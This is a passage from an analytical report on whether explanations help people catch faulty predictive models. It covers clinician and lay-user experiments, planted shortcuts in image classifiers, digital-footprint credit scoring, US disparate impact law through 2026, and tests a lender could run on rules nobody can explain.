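With heat maps, the limit rises to 33 percent. Both limits are rough because their intervals are wide. But much of the improvement comes from clinicians using the sound model better rather than catching the biased ones.

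A clinician who saw the model highlight bones still had to realise that bone density indicates age, that the model was therefore responding to age, and that age was a poor basis for diagnosing this patient. The last step was less obvious than it may sound, because older people do get pneumonia more often. Michigan Engineering published one of the X-rays, in which the model highlighted features outside the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, although the patient did not have it.

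The trial took place online, and its participants were younger than the average clinician, with a median age of 34. Their job was to decide on treatment, and other specialists might understand heat maps better. But heat maps don't always help specialists either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but this gain was not statistically significant.

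### One bedroom and three bathrooms

Heat maps only approximate what a model does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people do better when they can see a model's entire formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone in these groups saw the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

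In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price and each square foot added $1,000. This worked for ordinary apartments, but the model did not include the number of bedrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000, more than any sensible buyer would pay for them.

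Seeing the two-feature formula made people much better at guessing what the model would predict. It did not make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions unchanged. In the first experiment, people who could see a formula were worse at correcting the model's inflated price for the odd apartment. The next table gives the gap between people who saw the formula and people who did not in each experiment, in standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report. A positive figure means that people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price.

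| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates first | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Shorter test, with no guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message said that the layout was unusual | 0.00 |

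The totals for the first three experiments include some people who had no model or thought the model's predictions came from a human expert. The gaps are small to moderate, and those in the third experiment and the group with the warning are indistinguishable from zero.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd layout. The warning drew their attention back to it. In the third experiment, people examined each apartment before they saw the model, which may have had the same effect. A second possible cause is anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls later estimates towards it. People who saw the two-feature formula in the first two experiments could predict the inflated price accurately and had that figure in front of them when they gave their own. People who could not see the formula tended to assume the model would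 allow for the strange layout, so they started from a lower number.

Too much detail also made people less accurate on ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with all eight features made larger errors than any other group with a model.

The participants saw the model's actual formula, so a misleading explanation can't account for these results. But the researchers found the fault by reading that formula. They saw the weight on bathrooms, realised which apartments would expose it and invented one. They had time and were looking for a weakness, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A reviewer at Northfield who studies the model for a week before its release is more like the researchers, and a loan officer who sees its formula beside each application is more like the participants. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence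 against relying on the loan officer to catch faults than against relying on the reviewer.

The participants were not property experts, and all four experiments used the same kind of model for the same kind of task.

### Faults that nobody mentioned

A reviewer has more time, but she usually doesn't know what kind of fault to look for, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation. They planted shortcuts in image classifiers by adding a mark to the training pictures of one class only. The mark was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took pictures of other classes and added the mark:

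Spurious score = share of these pictures that the model then moves to the marked class

They counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every mark and every class.

They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". About half had trained a machine learning model themselves. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Participants worked with one of three kinds of explanation, or with predictions alone:

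- a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced the answer
- a score for how much the answer depended on a concept, such as stripes, that someone had chosen in advance
- the training pictures that had most influenced the answer.

None of the three explanations helped people who had not heard about the shortcuts. Among those who had, Adebayo and colleagues found evidence that only the concept scores were effective, and only when the mark was visible. Needing to know about the shortcut first severely limits the concept scores, because someone must already suspect stripes before she can ask for a score for stripes.

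The team also compared the explanations directly, without human judges. A practitioner who doesn't know about a hospital's tag may have only pictures without it, so the team checked whether a faulty model's explanations of such pictures differed from a normal model's. The explanations did not differ enough to identify the faulty model conclusively. Heat maps could also raise false alarms by highlighting a mark that the model did not use. They were less effective at showing reliance on a blurred background than on a tag.

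*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may. If so, software could compare explanations and alert a reviewer. But the people in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment had to notice the difference themselves, and a difference that a statistic detects may be too slight for a person to see.

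People who build models have similar trouble. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted common problems in a dataset, such as missing ages replaced with the average, and observed 11 data scientists as they used two popular tools, one based on additive models like the pneumonia model and the other on SHAP. They then surveyed 197 data scientists. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The study is better evidence of how people misuse such tools than of whether they would find more faults without them. But the replaced ages closely resemble the zeros that hospital staff entered for normal heart rates, which Caruana's team found on a graph. That team knew its method thoroughly and was investigating its own data, so its success may not carry over to a data scientist who has just installed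 the software.

### Three kinds of intuition

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* argued on theoretical grounds that an explanation can't help people recognise a wrong answer unless they have some knowledge of their own. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a different team, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), studied how people use such knowledge. They asked 26 participants, most of whom knew machine learning well, to think aloud as they made decisions. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with a model's predictions and explanations. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong about six of the 16.

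Participants used three kinds of intuition to overrule the model. One was intuition about the outcome. A participant who believed truck drivers can earn a lot for hauling private goods ignored a prediction that contradicted this.

People also used intuition about features, looking for one that seemed to count for too much or too little, or for a combination the model had missed. One participant noticed that the model had picked up the word "university" in a biography but not the word "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not a professor.

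They also had intuitions about the model's limits. For example, some distrusted predictions in which the model gave weight to gender, or expected it to do badly on biographies with an unusual format.

Every participant saw half of the cases with a list of weighted features or words from LIME. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases in the training data, with the model's prediction and the correct answer for each. The model was correct on 62.5 percent of the selected cases.

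| Task | Alone | With feature lists | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People shown examples did better than either they or the model did alone. People shown feature lists agreed with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their gains largely cancelled out their losses.

Examples helped participants more than feature lists did when the model was wrong. When participants had been right at first, they kept their correct answer in 24 of 38 cases with examples and 13 of 31 with feature lists. When they had been wrong too, they reached the right answer in 10 of 40 cases with examples and 3 of 47 with feature lists. Feature lists did better only when the model was right and the participant had been wrong at first. Participants then accepted the correction in 25 of 35 cases with feature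 lists and 26 of 42 with examples.

The most useful clue was that the model had been wrong about both of the similar cases. This happened 23 times. The model was wrong about the new case every time, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of the 23. A weaker clue in the feature lists was a near balance between the features for and against an answer. This happened in 64 cases, but the model was right in 23 of them, and hardly anyone mentioned noticing the balance.

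Two similar cases with their correct answers are a very small track record for the model on people like this one. A feature list describes only the model, so it provides no track record. The examples therefore supplied part of what a reliabilist would ask for, and people could use them without understanding how the model worked. The five participants who had done worst alone also improved with examples, from 43.8 to 52.5 percent.

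Examples also left people freer to think for themselves. Some participants said that highlighted words led them to scan the colours instead of reading the biography. When shown exact weights, people could dispute the size of a number and reject a correct prediction over a trivial disagreement. When they couldn't judge the weights, they tended to defer to the model. With examples, they only had to judge whether two people were alike, and they sometimes learned something. One participant changed her answer from psychologist to teacher after seeing from a similar biography that an organisation the person belonged to was connected with teaching.

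The sample was small, and Chen and colleagues advise readers to treat the numbers as exploratory. The choice of examples also matters. They cite an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which examples did no better than feature lists, but that study used only examples the model had classified correctly, so participants could not see the model fail.

People were poor judges of what helped them. Eleven participants preferred feature lists, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature lists had done better with examples.

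### Convincing explanations and true ones

Language models can now explain their answers in fluent sentences, which are easier to follow than a chart of weights. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affected 308 people who used a language model's answers to factual questions. The explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, as feature lists had in the think-aloud study. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

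These results agree with the older findings and extend them to a newer technology. They also suggest that sources, like the examples, can help, because they give people something outside the model to check. Contradictions are a less dependable safeguard, because training a model to write more consistent explanations would remove one of the signs that had made people careful, even if its answers were no more accurate.

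Developers often make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful to the model. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) criticise researchers who promote an explanation method by showing that its heat maps highlight the same parts of an object that a person would look at. A method that passes this test may match people's expectations instead of the model. A faithful heat map of the wolf model would look wrong, because the model relied on the snow. A method designed to produce sensible-looking pictures might highlight the animal's face and hide the fault.

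According to Freiesleben and König, an explanation has to give the actual reasons for a decision, not just good ones. If Northfield's model refuses applicants for using the website but the lender cites their missed payments, an expert who reviews these statements is judging how well the lender finds good reasons, and may approve them all without learning anything about the model.

But unfaithful explanations are only one cause of failure. People missed the fault in the apartment formula even though the formula was completely faithful, and the heat maps in the clinicians' trial highlighted the bones, as the researchers intended. Better explanation methods would not have solved the problem in those experiments, because people had the relevant information and did not use it.

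### Stories that fit either way

When people do use the information, they may explain a fault away. Selbst and Barocas found themselves doing this. They remembered that the model had relied on snow, but they disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had stood in it and had to look up the original paper. Either mistake is easy to understand, because wolves live in snowy places and huskies pull sledges. Selbst and Barocas conclude that the account would have been just as compelling if the error had been the other way round.

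A reviewer's explanation for a rule is no evidence for it if she could also have explained the opposite rule. Suppose she approves of the address rule because people who have just moved have recently satisfied a landlord. If the model had preferred people who had lived somewhere for years, she might have said that they were settled and dependable. She is about equally likely to find an explanation whether the rule reflects something real or a clerk's habit of entering zero, so her approval should not change anyone's confidence in the rule.

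Northfield could test for this by showing half of its reviewers the real rule and half a reversed version, without telling anyone which they had. If both groups approved equally often, their approval would be no evidence that the rule was right. Much more frequent objections to the reversed version would suggest that the reviewers knew enough to tell the two apart. Doctors would probably pass such a test on asthma because they expect its effect to go in a particular direction and know why, but few people have a firm expectation about the effect of time at an address.

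### What the dermatologists did differently

Expert judgement worked well in at least one audit of real systems. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that look like it. DeGrave had earlier exposed the shortcuts in systems that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays.

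The team trained software to alter photographs of skin realistically until a classifier's output changed. Dermatologists then compared the altered images and identified the medically meaningful features that differed. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in a mark, but also on features that should not matter, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

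The task suited the dermatologists, who had years of practice in describing how skin looks. The altered images showed them what had changed, whereas a heat map would have left them to guess whether the classifier was responding to the skin's colour, its texture or something else. They also did not have to think of a shortcut in advance, as participants using concept scores did. Because they were describing differences, not treating a patient or saying whether they trusted a system, a classifier's answer was less likely to sway them.

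Like other audits of real models, this one does not show how many faults the auditors missed. An altered image can also change several things at once, and a doctor may name the one she finds easiest to see. The method is still a good way to generate suspicions, which explanations failed to do in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. An evaluator can then test each suspicion separately, for instance by changing only the colour balance of new photographs and counting how many of the model's answers change.

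### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, expected to disagree about when experts' intuitions are reliable. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain dependable cues, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback. Nurses in intensive care can learn to sense that a newborn has an infection before tests confirm it, because infected infants show subtle but consistent signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers also get plenty of practice, but the public information they study contains too few reliable clues about which stocks will do well. People's confidence in their intuitions is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold.

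Kahneman and Klein were not writing about people who review models, so applying their conditions to reviewers is this report's inference. A doctor may satisfy both conditions when she diagnoses pneumonia, but judging whether a model has learned a sensible rule about pneumonia is a different task. Her knowledge that asthma is dangerous applies directly to that task, but her experience does not teach her how models go wrong, what a heat map looks like when one does, or how often a strange curve comes from a clerical error.

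Shortcuts probably don't follow regular patterns, because they come from accidents in how people collected the data. A hospital's tag, the pinkness of a tissue image and a missing branch number have little in common on the surface. But some kinds of accident recur, such as a zero that stands for an empty box, and a reviewer could learn to recognise those.

Feedback is even scarcer. If a reviewer at Northfield rejects a rule, the lender removes it and she never finds out how it would have performed. If she approves a bad one, the resulting defaults come years later, mixed with defaults that have other causes. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. A lender that charges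 higher interest to people its reviewers distrust could similarly cause some of the defaults that appear to prove the reviewers right.

An organisation could give reviewers better feedback by showing them a mixture of sound models and models with deliberately planted shortcuts, and telling them after each one whether they judged it correctly. Clinicians could practise in the same way on heat maps of biased and unbiased models. This would train reviewers and measure how accurate their judgement is, though only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

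The organisation would need to count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rules are faulty, and that Northfield's reviewers object to 80 percent of the faulty rules and 20 percent of the sound ones.

| | Reviewers object | Reviewers approve |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rules (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Sound rules (950) | 190 | 760 |

Of the 230 rules they object to, only 40, or 17 percent, are faulty, so a lender that deleted every rule its reviewers disliked would mostly delete sound ones. But of the 770 rules they approve, only 10, or 1.3 percent, are faulty, compared with 5 percent before the review. Reviewers this good would be worth employing, as long as Northfield tested each rule they objected to before deciding whether to remove it. If they objected to sound and faulty rules equally often, as the participants who weren't warned about shortcuts roughly did, 5 percent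 of the rules they approved would still be faulty, the same as without a review.

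## What to do with predictive relationships that make no sense to experts

Reviewers have no useful opinion about some rules, either for or against. Selbst and Barocas illustrate this by imagining a different result in the pneumonia study. Doctors could tell that the asthma rule was backwards, but if the model had instead linked the risk of death to skin cancer, they would not have known what to think. Selbst and Barocas argue that it would be wrong to dismiss such a link as an accident of the data, even though no expert could explain it.

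In a similar but real finding, employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed in their jobs longer. The chief analytics officer of the company involved suggested that they were informed consumers who had made an active choice. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result.

### Predicting default from a mistyped email address

The best evidence that strange features can be valuable comes from lending. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each order was in effect a short loan. A customer counted as having defaulted if the shop passed the debt to a collection agency after three reminders, which happened on average three and a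 half months after the order.

The shop had a credit bureau score for 94 percent of the orders. It also recorded what Berg and colleagues call a digital footprint, the information people leave behind simply by visiting or registering on a website. The table shows default rates among customers with a bureau score.

| Customers | Default rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Ordered from a desktop computer | 0.74% |
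| Ordered from a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Used Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| Used Android | 1.79% |
| Ordered at night | 1.97% |
| Made a typing error in their email address | 5.09% |

Customers who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capitals. Default rates differed even more when features were combined. Mac users with an email address from T-Online, a relatively expensive internet provider, defaulted 0.36 percent of the time, compared with 4.30 percent for Android users with a Yahoo address.

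The bureau's score alone gave an AUC of 0.683, the footprint alone 0.696, and the two together 0.736, so the footprint contained information that the bureau did not have. In the version published in 2020, Berg and colleagues say more cautiously that the footprint matches the bureau's score.

Berg and colleagues suggest reasons for some of these patterns. Other research had found that owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of a high income. Late-night shopping may indicate poor self-control. Between 10 and 15 percent of the defaults were fraud, and fraudsters more often used email addresses containing numbers. But the researchers don't claim to have found the single reason why any feature predicts defaults, and the shop could predict them without knowing it.

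A feature can improve a model and still be a poor reason to refuse someone. About 1 percent of customers mistyped their email address, and roughly 95 percent of those who did still paid. A shop that refused all of them would turn away about 19 paying customers for every defaulter it avoided.

In *Discussion of “On the Rise of FinTechs”*, Wang (2019) found the evidence convincing but raised minor concerns about how the sample was selected and what the results imply for longer loans. The shop had already turned away customers with a predicted default rate above 10 percent, so the data can't show how well the footprint works for them. Berg and colleagues partly address the concern about longer loans by showing that the footprint also predicted later changes in people's credit scores, which is encouraging but only indirect evidence about a five-year loan.

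Some of these features are also easy to fake. Anyone can learn to use capital letters, although buying a more expensive phone costs money. Regulation B would require a lender to list "lower-case typing" among its reasons for a refusal if it were a principal factor, and the feature might then soon stop being predictive. Berg and colleagues worry more about how everyday life would change if people had to consider how everything they do online will look to a lender.

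### Keep the rule or drop it?

An organisation that can't judge a strange rule still has to decide whether to keep it. Selbst and Barocas find two default policies in the literature. Computer scientists such as Caruana and Ribeiro expect experts to remove the obviously bad rules, which leaves the merely strange ones in place. Some legal scholars would keep only the rules that people can make sense of, so they would reject a strange rule unless someone could defend it.

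Pauline Kim, one of these scholars, thinks that either some unobserved characteristic explains the browser finding or it is a coincidence, and that people can tell which by whether they can find a sensible explanation. If they can't find one, and the model disadvantages a legally protected group, she would make using the model illegal.

James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich take a similar position, using the example of an imaginary employer whose model selects applicants by their taste in music. Musical taste correlates with job performance, but also with membership in a protected group, and performance differs between the groups. If the employer can't explain why musical taste should matter, Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is using it to detect group membership. The employer could rebut this presumption with evidence.

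Selbst and Barocas object that the model might be detecting something else, such as an unmeasured trait that affects both musical taste and performance. They are right that the missing explanation doesn't show what the model is detecting, but this doesn't defeat the case for the presumption. A legal presumption also determines who has to investigate, and the employer has the data and staff to do so, which a rejected applicant lacks.

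The costs of each policy are easier to see at Northfield. Suppose its model contains the address rule, and the developers train a second model without it. On the 20,000 test loans, the second model approves 60 more defaulters and refuses 200 more people who would have repaid. With a loss of $4,000 on each default and a profit of $1,000 on each repaid loan, dropping the rule costs

60 × $4,000 + 200 × $1,000 = $440,000

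Accuracy falls from 83 to 81.7 percent, but this doesn't show who the 200 extra people are. Two possible results would produce the same drop in accuracy.

| Model | Reliable minority borrowers refused | Other reliable borrowers refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the address rule | 1,080 of 4,500 (24%) | 1,620 of 13,500 (12%) | 12 points |
| Without it, result 1 | 945 (21%) | 1,955 (14.5%) | 6.5 points |
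| Without it, result 2 | 1,260 (28%) | 1,640 (12.1%) | 15.9 points |

In the first case, a lender that keeps strange rules by default would refuse 135 reliable minority borrowers who would be approved under a model without the address rule, and it might never find out. In the second, a lender that drops strange rules by default would lose $440,000 and refuse an additional 180 reliable minority borrowers, whom the policy is meant to protect. Whether anyone can explain the address rule doesn't affect which result Northfield gets. Northfield can find out by training both models and comparing the financial results and how many reliable minority borrowers would be refused under each.

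If Northfield gets the first result, it still has to decide whether a smaller gap is worth $440,000 and 335 more refusals among other reliable borrowers.

Dropping strange features can also shut out people about whom a lender knows little else. In the German data, 15,591 orders came from customers with too little credit history for a bureau score. About 2.5 percent of them defaulted, so a shop that refused all such customers would turn away 39 who paid for each one who defaulted. On customers whose data was not used to fit the model, the footprint had an AUC of 0.688 for people without a score, about the same as for people with one. For someone with no borrowing history, a strange feature may be the only evidence for or against her.

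### Why causes don't have to make sense

Selbst and Barocas argue that causes can be just as baffling as correlations. This is a problem for the many people who dislike strange correlations and would allow a model to use only features that cause the outcome. Mood, sleep, food, deliberate choice and much else affect what a person does, and a careful experiment can reveal effects as unexpected as any correlation in old records. If Northfield proved that sleeping badly the night before signing a loan makes people more likely to default, it would still have to ask whether it should refuse tired people.

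Conversely, a feature can make sense to experts without being a cause. Missed payments on an old loan are an unsurprising predictor of default on a new one, but they probably don't cause it. Both may result from a shortage of money.

Someone who knows why a pattern exists can work out when it will stop, as doctors could with asthma. Causal models therefore offer more than the reliable predictions that, according to Selbst and Barocas, would be their only advantage in such cases. This is a reason to investigate causes, but it doesn't imply that they will be intuitive or fair.

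### Manifest relationships and the nexus advice

American law has dealt with the problem mainly through disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that appears neutral can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. An employer or lender can defend the practice as a business necessity, and the other side can reply that an equally effective alternative would do less harm.

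In employment cases, courts have required a test to have a "manifest relationship" to the job, a phrase from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Selbst and Barocas point out that a model can meet this requirement even if its features don't. If an employer has good reason to care how long staff stay, and the model predicts this accurately, the model has a manifest relationship to the job even though the browser feature on its own has none. People who want every feature to make sense are therefore asking for more than a statistical test of the whole model.

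*Keeping Fintech Fair* (Evans, 2017) comes closer to this stricter demand. Evans, who was the Federal Reserve Board's special counsel for fair lending, recommended that lenders use individual features that have a "nexus" with creditworthiness. Selbst and Barocas explain the advice as a precaution. A borrower who sued over a strange feature could argue that it was a poor substitute for a more sensible measure the lender should have used. A lender that kept to features with an obvious connection to creditworthiness would avoid that argument. Selbst and Barocas think it unclear whether the law forbids such substitutes.

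Device type shows how hard it is to apply the nexus test. A lender could say that Apple users tend to have higher incomes and that income affects repayment. That connection makes device type acceptable, but it also suggests replacing it with a better feature, income, which the lender could ask applicants for directly.

### Disparate impact in lending since 2025

Much of the legal pressure behind this advice has since weakened. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. In April 2025, an executive order required federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the order and is published by NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the change.

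The CFPB issued its new rule on 22 April 2026. The rule removed the effects test and states that there is no disparate impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

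The rule took effect on 21 July, and two groups of organisations have challenged it in court. The first, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in Washington, D.C., in May. These plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides have until 12 January 2027 to finish their written arguments (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*). In November, the CFPB urged the judge to uphold the rule, arguing that the challenge is largely a disagreement about policy (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*). The second case began in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

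Even if a court rules against the CFPB, borrowers refused credit in the meantime may get nothing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that such a ruling would therefore largely affect future conduct.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that disparate impact still applies to mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws recognising it remain in force. The rule change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car loans. The housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its own disparate impact regulations, but Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory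 effects even if HUD goes ahead.

So the address rule's legal position now depends on the type of loan. If Northfield used the rule for mortgages and it disadvantaged minority applicants, a court could require the lender to justify it. If Northfield used it for personal loans in a state without its own disparate impact law, federal regulators would look for intent, and a rule that an algorithm found and nobody can explain offers very little evidence of intent. Grimmelmann and Westreich wanted lenders and employers in this position to investigate, but the current legal rule gives Northfield less reason to do so.

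### Testing a rule that nobody can explain

An organisation can learn a lot about a strange rule without being able to explain it. It can start by testing the rule on new data to see whether the pattern was a coincidence. Suppose an algorithm tests 1,000 useless features, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, and keeps those that pass. About 50 will remain. If the developers repeat the test on fresh records, two or three will remain, and after a third round there is only about a one-in-eight chance that any will be left. Berg and colleagues checked that their results held for customers outside the data they had fitted the model to, and that the footprint was not just a proxy for the region or the time of the order.

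New records from the same company will contain the same quirks, however, so the best test uses records from a different site. If Northfield bought another lender's records and found that recent movers repaid no better there, the most likely explanation for its own pattern would be the zeros its clerks entered. A pattern can still be dangerous if it holds everywhere, as the asthma rule would if every hospital treated asthmatics the same way.

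#### Is it standing in for race?

Northfield can test Grimmelmann and Westreich's suspicion by looking within each group. Suppose 18 percent of its minority borrowers default and 7 percent of the others, regardless of how long they have lived at their address. If half of the borrowers with three years at their address belong to a minority, but only a tenth of recent movers do, the default rates will be

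Three years: 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 7% = 12.5%

Recent movers: 0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 7% = 8.1%

If the address rule predicted repayment across all borrowers but not within either racial group, that would strongly support the suspicion that it stands in for race. If recent movers repaid more often within both groups, the rule would have to reflect something besides race. That would support Selbst and Barocas's objection, but the rule could still be unfair, because the other factor could be a result of past discrimination. The test requires data on race, and Regulation B limits when lenders may collect it.

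#### Taking the feature out

Retraining a model without a feature shows how much the predictions depend on it. Adding the digital footprint to the bureau's score raised the AUC by 0.053, so the shop would lose that much by dropping the footprint. A small loss is harder to interpret, because the feature may never have mattered or another feature may have replaced it, as a missing branch number could replace the website.

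With images, removal can also destroy good evidence. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) describes a procedure for repairing medical models. Software picks out unusual images, or unusual patterns inside the model, and experts decide which ones reflect shortcuts. Developers then train the model to ignore the shortcuts and test it again. One such shortcut can arise in photographs of skin, where plasters appear mostly beside harmless marks, so a model can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a mark is benign.

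Pahde and colleagues warn that a shortcut may cover part of the image that doctors need, and that a model may represent the colours of a dangerous mark together with ordinary differences in skin tone. Removing one could then damage the other. The procedure also relies on experts to say what counts as a shortcut. They can do this for a plaster, but a valid signal could also look strange to them, and they might remove it for that reason alone.

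#### Running an experiment

Northfield's records include nobody it refused, but it could lend to some of the applicants the model would refuse. Suppose it lent to 100 applicants, chosen at random from those whom the model refuses only because of the address rule and to whom it gives a 30 percent chance of default. If the model is right, about 30 should default, and 95 percent of the time the number would be between 21 and 39. If their true risk is 10 percent, the number would usually be between 4 and 16. These ranges don't overlap, so 100 loans would be enough to tell the two possibilities apart.

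If the model is right, each loan loses an average of $500:

0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $4,000 = −$500

The whole experiment would then cost about $50,000, much less than the $440,000 that depends on the rule. But it would also harm the roughly 30 borrowers who would default on loans that Northfield expected them to struggle to repay. Smaller loans would limit that harm.

A different kind of experiment tests whether a feature is a cause. The company with the browser finding could give a random half of its new staff computers with a different browser already installed. If they stayed no longer than the rest, the browser would not be what keeps people in their jobs. It could still be a good predictor, because people who choose to install a different browser might differ from those who don't. An employer deciding whom to hire needs to know whether the prediction holds, while one trying to keep its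 staff longer needs to know the cause.

#### Looking for the hidden variable

The most informative test is to guess what the strange feature might be a proxy for, measure that, and add it to the model. If Northfield found that applicants' devices predicted default, it could add the applicants' verified income. If the device then made no difference to the predictions, Northfield could drop it and use income. If the device still mattered, income would not be the whole explanation.

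For the pneumonia patients, the answer could determine whether the rule is safe. Suppose patients with skin cancer were less likely to die. They might see doctors often and have their pneumonia caught early, in which case their risk could be lower even if the hospital treated them at home. Or staff might give them more intensive care, in which case sending them home would remove that protection. Records of earlier appointments and hospital treatment could help to distinguish these explanations. Until someone had checked, a hospital would be reckless to use the rule to decide whom to admit, however well it predicted deaths. A strange rule is less dangerous when decisions based on it can't change whatever makes its predictions accurate.

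A hospital that discards every predictive relationship experts don't recognise might lose useful information. Pierson and colleagues (2021) used a model to find signals in knee X-rays that accounted for pain that radiologists' usual grading had missed. If they had kept only the features radiologists could already explain, they would have discarded these signals, and the patients' pain would still have seemed to have no source in the knee.

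Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) went further by naming what their model had found. It had picked out facial features associated with judges' decisions to detain defendants. The researchers then had to describe those features in terms people could understand and test whether the named features were associated with detention. As in the dermatologists' audit, people supplied hypotheses that new data could test. The case also shows that explaining a pattern doesn't justify a rule based on it, because once people know that judges' decisions follow something in a defendant's face, they understand the pattern better and have a stronger reason to object to it.
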